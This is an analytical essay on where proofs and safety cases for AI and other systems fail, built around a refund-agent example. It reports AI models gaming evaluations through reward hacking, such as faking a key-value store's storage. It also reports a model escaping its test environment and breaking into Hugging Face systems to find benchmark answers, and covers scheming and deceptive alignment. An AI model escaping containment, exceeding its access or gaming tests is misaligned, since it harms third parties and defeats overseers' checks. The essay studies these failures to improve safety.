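Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers limit their claims to what they searched. Researchers should report, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, which measure influence on the output, rather than that "no deception circuit exists". If an analysis covers 30 per cent of the computation, the circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. Explanations that survive careful tests can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks far smaller than a language model learn the operations of mathematical groups. A second team proposed a different account in 2024, and a third found both incomplete in 2025.

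A positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one. If researchers find a state that tracks whether a claim is valid, and changing that state makes the agent deny valid claims, they have shown experimentally that the state affects the agent's decisions. They can also use it to construct an input on which the agent goes wrong, which refutes the behavioural claim whether or not the autoencoder is reliable. A negative finding has no such independent check, so its weight depends on how much of the network the researchers covered and whether the same method finds deception that others have planted.

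Barez and colleagues think researchers need to look inside a model to verify that a capability is absent or to detect intentions that don't show in its outputs. They also think the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. In one recent comparison, AI agents that audited other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations. Computing time is another limit, since one of the more detailed methods can take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Evidence from a model's internals, like a proof that uses its weights, also stops applying when the supplier retrains the refund agent, because the mechanism behind a behaviour can change even if the agent's test scores don't.

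## Where proved claims fail on real systems

Retraining the language model doesn't affect the proof about the refund checker, because that proof assumes nothing about the model. But the shop can lose more than its owners intended even if the proof is correct. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sort such failures into two kinds. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the written requirements. The model gap is the difference between the actual surroundings and the argument's description of them. In the shop's argument W, S ⊢ R, the model gap concerns W.

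### Two ways to break the refund agent

Suppose the shop gives the agent a second tool, which issues vouchers for future purchases. One morning the agent approves 1,000 euros of refunds, and the checker blocks further orders that day. The agent then sends forty disappointed customers a voucher for 50 euros each. S holds, because the refund orders sum to 1,000 euros. W and R hold too, since only 1,000 euros leaves the account. Yet the agent has given away another 2,000 euros of the shop's goods. The owners wanted to limit their losses, but the requirement they wrote covers only bank transfers. This is a requirement gap, and a better proof of R wouldn't help.

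Suppose there are no vouchers and the agent approves a single refund of 600 euros. The gateway sends it to the bank, which pays, but the bank's confirmation arrives too late. The gateway treats the payment as failed and tries again, so the bank pays twice and 1,200 euros leaves the account. S still holds, but R is false because the assumption in W that the gateway pays each order at most once is wrong. This is a model gap. The engineer could instead assume only that the gateway pays each order at most twice. Then L ≤ A in the earlier derivation becomes L ≤ 2A, and the daily limit in S has to drop to 500 euros.

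Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the other. If R counted vouchers, the gateway would still pay twice after a timeout, and if the bank detected repeated orders, R would still not count vouchers.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap. It exists when the evaluator, the procedure that decides whether a program is acceptable, passes a program that violates the written requirements within the model. For example, the faulty checker compares each order with the limit but never updates its total. A test suite that sends one order a day will pass it, although two orders of 600 euros on the same day would reveal the fault. This fault doesn't come from a requirement the owners forgot to write down or from how the real gateway works. A sound proof covers every sequence of orders that the model allows, so nobody could have proved S for this checker. Once the requirements and the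 model are fixed, a proof closes the evaluation gap, provided that the proof tool works.

A program that passes a faulty evaluation may still never do harm, for instance because the gateway never times out. An argument that is sound when people accept it can also fail later. If the gateway company introduces automatic retries next year, W becomes false even if the shop changes nothing.

### Optimisation against a fixed evaluator

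An AI agent that tries thousands of programs against the same evaluator is much more likely to find these gaps than ordinary programmers, who fall into them by accident, because each test result gives the agent more information about what the evaluator rewards. In one of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, an optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. Its version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values predictably, so the program saved only the starting number of the sequence and recomputed each value when a test read it.

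Both gaps contributed. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users send, because this seemed too obvious to mention. Real users' values are also unpredictable. In another example, the requirement gap alone was enough to cause the failure. An optimiser had to balance the load between the parts of a neural network that each handle some of the inputs, called "experts". It improved its score by sending no inputs to some of them.

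Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they stress that it requires no deception. If the shop's developers train the agent to satisfy as many customers as possible without breaking S, training will favour the vouchers, whether or not anything inside the agent represents them as a loophole. The agent may also widen a gap by assuming the gateway offers a function that doesn't exist, which Krentsel and colleagues classify as a hallucination of the model. Or it might silently drop repeated refund requests because of a business rule nobody made, which they classify as a hallucination of the requirements.

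Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all work from the same documents. Ten more AI systems could check the proof of R against W and S and find it valid. Somebody can learn about the vouchers only by asking the owners what they want, and about the retries only by looking at the gateway.

### Thule

The most famous example of a model gap is the false alarm that the rising moon set off at Thule, although nobody had proved the warning system correct. According to Smith, who relied on newspaper reports, the people who met to assess the threat on 5 October 1960 didn't believe the alarm because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

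A proof that the system raises the alarm only during an attack would have needed a premise such as "only missiles return echoes like these". The theorem would have been true, but its premise was false because the moon returns such echoes too. Everyone involved knew about the moon, so writing the premise down might have made someone think of it, although Smith sees no reason to expect this. When the staff first understood the problem, they tried to override the alarm, but this also relied on a false premise, that the undersea telephone cable was working. An iceberg had cut it. On another occasion, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer, which then came into service automatically. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulation for a real attack.

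### Three distributed systems with proofs

Thule had no theorem, so it isn't evidence of how proved systems fare. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three systems whose developers had written machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make these servers behave like a single server to their clients. Chapar is designed to meet a weaker requirement, that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. Each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

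Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code, randomly disturbed network traffic and files, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, also occurred in the others. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, whereas even mature unverified systems have many. But they found 16 bugs elsewhere, most of them in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network.

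| Where | Bugs | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi treats the first part of a client's request as the whole request | The server crashes |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools run with incompatible libraries | The tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't promise to carry out each request exactly once | A duplicated packet makes the system carry out a request twice |

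One of the shim-layer bugs closely resembles the double payment. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by UDP, an internet protocol that may lose packets or deliver them twice. In the test that exposed the bug, one client stored "NA" under a name and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. Then a duplicate of the first packet arrived, and the server applied it again. A third client could now read "Reply" but found "NA" where the request should have been. The theorem about the algorithm is true, but its premise about the network was false. The other shim-layer bugs also came from false premises, since in each case the shim did not behave as the verified code expected.

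The specification bugs, by contrast, are requirement gaps. A proof that IronFleet meets its specification can be correct, and its assumptions about the network true, while the system still fails to meet a user's expectation that every request takes effect exactly once. Faults in the verification tools cast more doubt on the theorems themselves, because a tool that accepts incorrect programs may report a proof where none exists. Such faults reopen the evaluation gap, though Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol that violated its theorem because of one.

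The components at the edge of the verified code were usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues therefore wrote testing tools for this edge rather than for the verified components. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small number to generalise from. The study also left out the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it gives no evidence that these parts are free of faults.

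### Compilers

A compiler translates human-written programs into instructions for a processor. Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because verified and unverified ones do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random programs in the language C. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

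For this to work, every random program must have exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning, such as signed integer overflow, and 52 in which the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith analyses its programs as it generates them and adds checks to avoid these situations.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a short function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Such errors matter for proofs about other software because a proof about a program's source code does not establish anything about the instructions a faulty compiler produces from it.

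One of the compilers was CompCert, parts of which its developers had proved correct. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unproved parts that made it produce wrong code without any warning. The proved parts did much better. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that all the other compilers had errors in the middle end, the stage between reading the program and producing instructions, while CompCert had none there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

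So the tests gave no reason to think that CompCert's theorem was false, but they disproved the premise that the compiler's unproved parts worked. The six years of testing are strong evidence about the kinds of program that Csmith generated, but Csmith left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and several other features of C. Yang and colleagues add that a verified compiler is only as good as its formal description of the two languages it translates between, and that such descriptions are complex and prone to error.

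### The Wi-Fi handshake

A system can also fail in a gap between two proofs. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, security researchers at KU Leuven, published an attack that doesn't need the key. If the access point gets no answer to its third message, it sends that message again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the counter that numbers their packets.

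The theorem about the handshake remained true, because the key stayed secret. But its model stopped once the two sides agreed on a key and didn't cover installing it. Proofs about the encryption method assume that a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The restarted counter broke this assumption, which let attackers decrypt packets. Anyone who took the two kinds of proof together as a guarantee of private communication had added a premise that neither contained. As with the gateway, the failure began when one side waited too long for a reply and sent a message again.

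### Evaluations that were not isolated

AI companies test their models' hacking ability in environments that are supposed to be isolated from real computers. In July 2026, two developers reported cases in which the environment was not isolated. According to Krentsel and colleagues' summary of the reports, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to get out of its test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Krentsel and colleagues quote a forensic analysis that calls this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

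In the other case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had gained access to production systems belonging to three organisations. A partner had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet although their instructions said they couldn't.

No theorem failed at either company, because the isolation had been assumed rather than proved. Containment verification makes the same assumption, called effect exclusivity. A proof about what a model can do through its permitted actions would have been valid in both cases, but it wouldn't have covered the route the model took. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't help, because the instruction only states the assumption.

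Krentsel and colleagues find requirement gaps here too. The OpenAI task rewarded solutions but did not require the model to work them out inside the test environment. In Anthropic's case, nothing required the models to stop and ask when their surroundings contradicted their instructions. Krentsel and colleagues also say that the Claude models hallucinated, because they kept treating real systems as part of the exercise despite evidence to the contrary. This is only partly fair, since the false assumption came from the evaluators' own instructions. Anthropic described its case as an operational failure more than an alignment failure. But a claim that a test can't harm outsiders has to hold even when the model is confused, and here closing the connection would have been enough to ensure that.

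### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

After a failure, people can amend what they wrote. The shop's owners can add vouchers to R, and the engineer can add retries to W. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that such amendments are complete.

To close the requirement gap, someone would have to show that the owners would accept every behaviour the requirements allow. The owners can't write down all their verdicts in advance. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule, and some of what they want becomes clear only when something surprises them. For example, a shop may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Training a program to imitate the owners' judgement doesn't help, because two such programs can agree with every verdict the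 owners have given and still disagree about vouchers.

Whether a model leaves out something important depends on the world, so no proof inside the model can settle it. The same question arises if engineers extend the model or try to describe the whole world formally, because the result is still a model. They can test the system in the world, but some conditions, such as large outages and break-ins, are too dangerous or expensive to try, and others don't exist yet. Deployment can also create new conditions. For example, customers who find out that the agent hands out vouchers once the refund limit is reached may start to complain in the afternoon.

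This argument is sound but easy to overstate. Nobody can prove by deduction that a gap is closed, and experience so far doesn't cover every future condition, but it doesn't follow that any particular gap is open. The gateway may pay each order exactly once for as long as the shop exists, and the owners may have very good evidence that it will.

Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded properties. An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255 and outputs (x + y) mod 256, the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. If that is all anyone wants from it, this formula states the requirement exactly. The model consists of the 65,536 possible input pairs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic, so a computer can check every case. Both gaps are then closed for this property. Anyone who also cares about speed, power consumption or heat has to extend the requirement and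 the model, and each extension may introduce new gaps.

The adder is a mathematical object defined by the fixed rules of Boolean logic. For 200 and 100 it outputs 44, but an overheated chip might output something else, and the certificate doesn't cover the chip. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this gap for digital hardware in general, where the usual models narrow it only as far as they match the manufactured device. In mathematics, the model gap can disappear because the proof is about the formal system itself. A requirement gap still remains if someone has translated an informal conjecture into the wrong formula.

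The refund checker has one claim of each sort. "The orders that the checker sends between two midnights on its own clock sum to at most 100,000 cents" is nearly as bounded as the claim about the adder, apart from the hardware. "The owners lose at most 1,000 euros a day" isn't bounded, because no one can list every way a shop can lose money.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI programme proves that a system meets its specification relative to a model of the world, so it depends on closing gaps between model and reality that are far larger than the gateway's. Some advocates of such proofs have hoped to show that an AI system never lies, escapes or invents a biological weapon.

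Critics of these hopes point to the limits of what engineers can prove today. Developers used formal verification to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the lander would land. The critics think that other threats are harder still. They argue that proving a DNA sequence can't harm people would require simulating a human body, starting from more detailed measurements of its initial state than anyone can currently make. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

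Defenders reply that everyday physics is already formalised. Quantum field theory and general relativity together seem to account for everything that happens in ordinary life, and engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and electronic circuits. This is a good answer to the objection that physics lacks a complete set of rules, at least for ordinary conditions, but knowing the equations does not give engineers a usable model. They don't predict how water freezes by starting from quarks. They use approximations that suit a particular task and take many of their numbers from experiments, so every step from the basic equations to the model in a proof adds premises.

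The defenders themselves give an example of how such a premise can fail. In most proofs about software, a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. This is possible under the equations of electromagnetism but not in the digital model. A defender can conclude that proofs should include a model of the electronics. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the question of what the larger model omits would remain.

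A published response to the critics argues, more convincingly, that a world model can be useful without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not the actual value, as long as it includes everything the world can do. This is correct, and it is why trace inclusion had to hold in only one direction in the bridge premise for the refund agent. The objection that we would need to simulate every cell therefore fails for requirements that a conservative model can support.

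Weaker assumptions about the gateway require a lower daily limit. Suppose the engineer assumes only that the gateway pays each order at most twice and no later than three days after approval. The payments on any one day can then come from four days of orders, each paid twice. If the checker allows ℓ euros of orders a day, up to 2 × 4 × ℓ euros can leave the account in one day, so ℓ can be at most 125 to keep this within 1,000 euros. The guarantee now holds despite weekends and timeouts, but the agent can refund only an eighth as much. If the engineer assumes nothing about how often the gateway pays, the only safe limit is zero.

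A model that allows everything is always sound, so the dispute is about whether sound models can also exclude enough. Some critics doubt that such models exist for the problems that matter most. The response accepts part of this criticism, since it suggests using the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and software security, but not for chatbots, whose use of language is too open to specify.

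*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* works out an example in the physical world. A neural network drives the car, and simpler, verified code limits what the network may do according to a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows these rules doesn't cause an accident if its sensors work and everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Engineers would use known failure rates for the sensors, as they do for other hardware, to bound the probability that the car causes a crash.

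The proposal seems workable, but it has both gaps. The author later added conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps in front of the car away from a crossing and that no meteor or lightning strikes it. The requirement also became weaker, changing from "the car doesn't crash" to "the car doesn't cause a crash". The author defends this by pointing out that people call a driver safe even if someone else could run into her. That standard is reasonable for assigning blame, though a passenger may care more about whether the car crashes at all.

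Defenders give a similar answer about DNA. They propose to prove only that a synthesis machine will make nothing outside a list that a biosafety board has approved, not that the sequences are harmless. The proof needs no model of the human body because the board judges the biology. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the theorem about the machine is still true.

Even with this modest version, a buyer who has checked the proof still has to find out whether her machine is the one it describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Someone has to inspect the machine, perhaps repeatedly, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't. Defenders propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would make inspection easier, but people would still need evidence that the hardware works as described.

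A guarantee about a dangerous system can be worth having even if it is not certain, contrary to one objection. A 1 per cent chance that a machine makes a pathogen would be far too high, but a well-supported bound of one in a billion would be very valuable. Some also object that planning to monitor a system while it runs shows a lack of belief in the guarantee, but monitoring is reasonable because the guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, and a monitor can check some of them.

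The critics are right that no proof by itself guarantees a physical outcome, and that nobody has a model on which to base a proof of claims such as "this AI never lies". But guarantees with explicit conditions are possible for some physical systems, as the defenders argue, and a cautious model can replace an exact one. Krentsel and colleagues note how much AI systems have improved at mathematics, where a proof checker can grade every attempt, and making proofs easier to produce would close many evaluation gaps. The model gap is harder to close. The defenders' most convincing examples are narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings, such as following a list or keeping to traffic rules, while their case for needing guarantees rests largely on AI systems that could act almost anywhere. They have not yet demonstrated a model of such open surroundings that is both sound and tight enough to be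 useful.

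## How the assumptions behind a claim are argued and monitored

Nobody can certify that the shop's requirements and model are complete, but the owners still have to decide whether to switch on the refund agent. Engineers in many industries write a safety case for such decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment. There may therefore be a good safety case for running the agent in an ordinary month but not for running it during the Christmas rush.

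*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, the evidence is at the bottom, and the arguments in between explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template for AI systems because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The shop's logs of 200 quiet days also need an argument for why the coming days will be like those.

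### Where the proof goes

The main claim for the refund agent could be that at most 1,000 euros leaves the account on any day over the next year. The derivation W, S ⊢ R breaks this claim into smaller ones. A complete safety case also needs the claim that R is the right requirement.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| R follows from W and S | A derivation that a proof checker has accepted | The proof checker may have a fault |
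| The agent keeps to S | A proof about the code that blocks orders, and tests on the computer that runs it | Someone could reset the clock |
| Money leaves the account only to pay orders that the agent has approved | The bank's list of who can make payments | An employee may be using the agent's login |
| The gateway pays each order at most once | The contract and 200 days of payment records | The gateway may try again after a timeout |
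| The gateway pays the amount ordered, on the day of approval | The same contract and records | The gateway may hold weekend orders |
| R covers the losses that the owners care about | The owners' verdicts on a set of invented days | R doesn't count vouchers |

Proofs support only the first two rows. The next three rows are the environment assumptions, and their evidence is documents, records and inspections. Only the second row is about the agent's own workings, and it is the only row that would need different evidence if the shop relied on the language model to follow instructions instead.

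### Defeaters

The last column lists defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubting a step in the argument. A defeater can contradict a claim directly, for example if a customer reports that she received the same refund twice. It can also be a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the payment records may be incomplete. Even if the evidence is sound, a defeater can be a reason to doubt the inference drawn from it. For example, no payment timed out in those 200 days, so the records don't show what the gateway does after a timeout.

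The engineer can test this last defeater by forcing a timeout on the gateway's test server. If the gateway does not pay a second time, she records the result next to the defeater. A colleague may then add a new defeater, that the test server runs a different version of the software from the real one. If the gateway pays twice, the original defeater is correct, and she has to weaken the assumption and lower the limit in S.

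This could go on forever, so people need a rule for when to stop. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow one from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. She calls a simplification a felicitous falsehood if it is false but true enough for its purpose. For example, "The gateway pays immediately" is off by a few seconds, which matters only for orders just before midnight. Barrett and colleagues want the writers of a safety case to search for such simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision, and the bridge premise is a claim of this kind.

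### The assumption-failure bound

If a proof excludes harm whenever its assumptions hold, harm can occur only when at least one of them fails. Write H for harm and Fᵢ for the failure of assumption i. With three assumptions,

P(H) ≤ P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃)

Suppose the engineer estimates that the three assumptions about payments have a 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent and 2 per cent chance of failing at some point in the next year. The probability of harm in that year is then at most the sum of these, 3.5 per cent.

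The second inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the probability that at least one assumption fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98, or about 3.47 per cent. If they tend to have a common cause, such as a bad software update at the gateway company, that probability can be as low as 2 per cent. Harm may also be rarer than failure. For example, a gateway that holds two small orders over a weekend breaks an assumption without taking the shop over its limit.

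A more reliable proof hardly changes the bound. If there is a 0.01 per cent chance that the proof checker accepted a faulty derivation, the total is 3.51 per cent, and removing all doubt about the checker lowers it only to 3.5 per cent. Halving the largest of the three probabilities lowers it to 2.5 per cent. The calculation does not cover losses through vouchers, because the proof excludes only violations of R.

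The owners still have to decide whether 3.5 per cent is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues describe the principle behind much British safety regulation: a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Whoever is responsible for the risk may accept what remains once reducing it further would cost grossly more than it gains. If a breach would cost the shop about 2,000 euros, the expected loss is at most 70 euros a year. That justifies turning on a free gateway setting that rejects repeated orders, but not paying a clerk to check every refund.

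### Where the numbers come from

The best source is a long record of the same component in similar use. By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 300 years of records without a double payment to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly probability of one is below 1 per cent. She could instead collect one year of records from each of 300 similar shops. But if the shops all use the same gateway software, one bad update would affect them all, so their records are not 300 independent trials.

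Other assumptions give the engineer nothing to count. Either an employee has the agent's login today or nobody does, and "0.5 per cent" is how likely the engineer thinks it is that someone has it, after looking at the bank's list. A colleague who has seen more offices might say 5 per cent, and neither could point to an error in the other's estimate. Using the colleague's figure would raise the bound from 3.5 to 8 per cent.

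Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to state what she has not understood and whether it matters. For example, one of the shop's owners could write that nobody knows how likely a shared login is, and that the bound would be 8 per cent if the colleague is right. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work next to people. The company wants an AI coding agent to write product code. The danger they considered is scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims.

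### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Because assumptions can become false later, Krentsel and colleagues want important ones to be "explicit, monitored, and versioned". Engineers can use ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, to derive monitors for such assumptions from the model used in a proof.

One of their examples is a water tank. Let x be the amount of water in the tank and m its capacity. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The controller may choose only flows with f ≤ (m − x)/ε, and the model assumes the amount of water changes at exactly the rate f. The tank then gains at most ε · f ≤ m − x in ε seconds, so it can't overflow.

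The proof covers every run of the model, and the monitor has to find out whether the real tank is still following one. It takes two successive measurements, x and, t seconds later, x⁺, and tests whether the model has a run that leads from the first to the second. A search through possible runs would be too slow while the tank is filling. ModelPlex does this work in advance, using the rules of a logic for physical systems to turn the question into plain arithmetic. Each transformation is itself a proof step, so the engineer doesn't have to trust that someone wrote the monitor correctly. Leaving aside the conditions for draining, the result for the tank is

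f ≤ (m − x)/ε and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and x⁺ = x + f · t

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 60 litres and ε = 10 seconds. The controller may set the inflow to at most 4 litres per second, and it sets it to 3. After ten seconds the model predicts 90 litres, but the sensor reads 97. The tank hasn't overflowed yet, but water must be entering from somewhere else at 0.7 litres per second, so the proof no longer applies. If the controller carried on, it could set the inflow to 0.3 litres per second, and with the extra water the tank would have to hold 107 litres ten seconds later. The monitor instead triggers a fallback, such as closing the inlet.

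How much the fallback can guarantee depends on which condition failed. The monitor can check the limit on f before the controller's choice takes effect, much as the refund checker blocks an order. If only this condition fails, the tank still fits the model, so closing the inlet is provably safe. If x⁺ is wrong, the tank no longer fits the model, and the proof doesn't cover the fallback either. For example, water may be arriving through another pipe, which closing the inlet won't stop.

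For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer also derive monitors that allow for departures from the model up to a stated size. If the model permits up to 1 litre per second of unexplained inflow, the controller has to leave room for it, so at 60 litres its highest permitted flow drops from 4 to 3 litres per second. At 97 litres it would have to drain at least 0.7 litres per second, which exactly cancels the leak in this example. Monitors need some allowance anyway, because real sensors are never exact and the equation for x⁺ would otherwise fail at almost every measurement.

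ModelPlex changes what the engineer has to assume. The bridge premise covered every run the system can produce, while the monitor checks only the current run, up to the latest measurement. In exchange, she has to assume that the sensors are right and the fallback arrives in time. For example, if a monitor catches nine out of ten failures of the shop's 2 per cent assumption early enough to prevent harm, that assumption's contribution to the bound falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, which lowers the bound from 3.5 to 1.7 per cent.

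### What a monitor misses

A monitor compares measurements with the model, so it can't detect a departure that leaves the measurements unchanged. Suppose the inlet is closed in the model and the level sensor is stuck at 60 litres. The model and the sensor both give 60 litres, even while the tank overflows. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way. A monitor also can't check an assumption until a situation arises that tests it. If a payment gateway pays twice after timeouts, its records won't show the fault until a payment times out.

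Other violations come to light too late. If the shop compares its orders with the bank statement every morning, it will discover a double payment of 1,200 euros only after R has failed. It can then prevent only further breaches. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models has a similar delay. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. So even when everyone meets the deadlines, an hour may pass before the pause, and an agent can make many payments or network connections in that time.

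Barrett and colleagues note three timing challenges to the claim that RobotCorp can shut down its coding agent. There is a delay between detection and response, and the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers. Some of the agent's code may also already be in robots that customers have bought, and shutting down the agent would not remove that code.

### Aviation

Developers of flight software follow DO-178C, guidance published by the American standards body RTCA. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. They must also describe and justify every assumption of the analysis, such as those about the computer that will run the software or the range of the input data.

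Suppose a proof assumes that a speed reading always lies between 0 and 500 knots. The developer could justify this with the sensor's documentation, or she could add code that rejects all other readings. Adding the code turns an assumption about the surroundings into a provable claim about the software.

If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property survives translation into the instructions that the processor executes. Whatever the developer has proved, DO-333 still requires some testing on the type of computer the software will run on. Those tests provide evidence that the machine behaves as the proof assumes. DO-178C sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would be worse, but it doesn't convert them into a probability of failure. Aviation developers therefore argue for a proof's assumptions one at a time and don't have to combine them into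 a single figure such as 3.5 per cent.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Safety cases for advanced AI rely much less on proof. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. They also think many AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with tests as one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it.

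Their own case study tries to correct this. Its main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context, and one of the dangers it covers is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The argument has a branch for each stage of the model's life:

- During development, training made the model's written reasoning more faithful, and a study of its internals improved the developers' understanding of how aware it is of its situation.
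- At deployment, oversight by another model limited deceptive behaviour.
- After deployment, monitoring detects unfaithful reasoning.

The claim about oversight concerns behaviour, while those about faithfulness concern internals, because reasoning is faithful only if it reflects the process that produces the answer. The study of the model's awareness relies on internals most directly, since its evidence is that interpretability tools found signs of awareness in fewer than X per cent of test cases. The "X" and the study's other figures are placeholders, because the study illustrates the form of an argument and doesn't make a case for any real system. Even a real and very low figure would have an obvious defeater, since the tools may have missed signs of awareness. A better understanding of the model's awareness reduces the risk only if the developers act on it.

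*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is closer in form to W, S ⊢ R. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge and receive a reward for winning. A developer has to defend four claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where no debater could do much better with another strategy. The second is that at any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. The third is that further training during use doesn't push this share above a limit ε. The fourth is that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

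None of these claims is about internals, but the first covers strategies that the debaters have never tried, and evidence about internals might help to rule those out. The argument also makes an assumption about the surroundings, that people reward correct answers reliably enough. The last claim depends entirely on the use. One mistake in a thousand may be acceptable when customers ask about opening hours, but not when each answer can move a million euros.

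OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) on 28 September, after its agents had escaped from their test environments over the summer. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model. They rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

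The containment claim is about the system's boundary and amounts to what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now supports this claim by cutting its training computers off from the internet and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, this is good evidence that containment holds for models of similar ability, but weaker evidence that it will hold for the next, more capable one.

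OpenAI's guidelines also assign someone to search for defeaters. According to Bu Shuqing's report for the news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the team running the training has to respond. Several senior leaders can each veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs. This is a sensible rule for a relativised claim, because the argument no longer supports the claim once an assumption fails, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

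In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts listing risks one by one. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. He is right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that the model is aligned, even though the claim about containment held.

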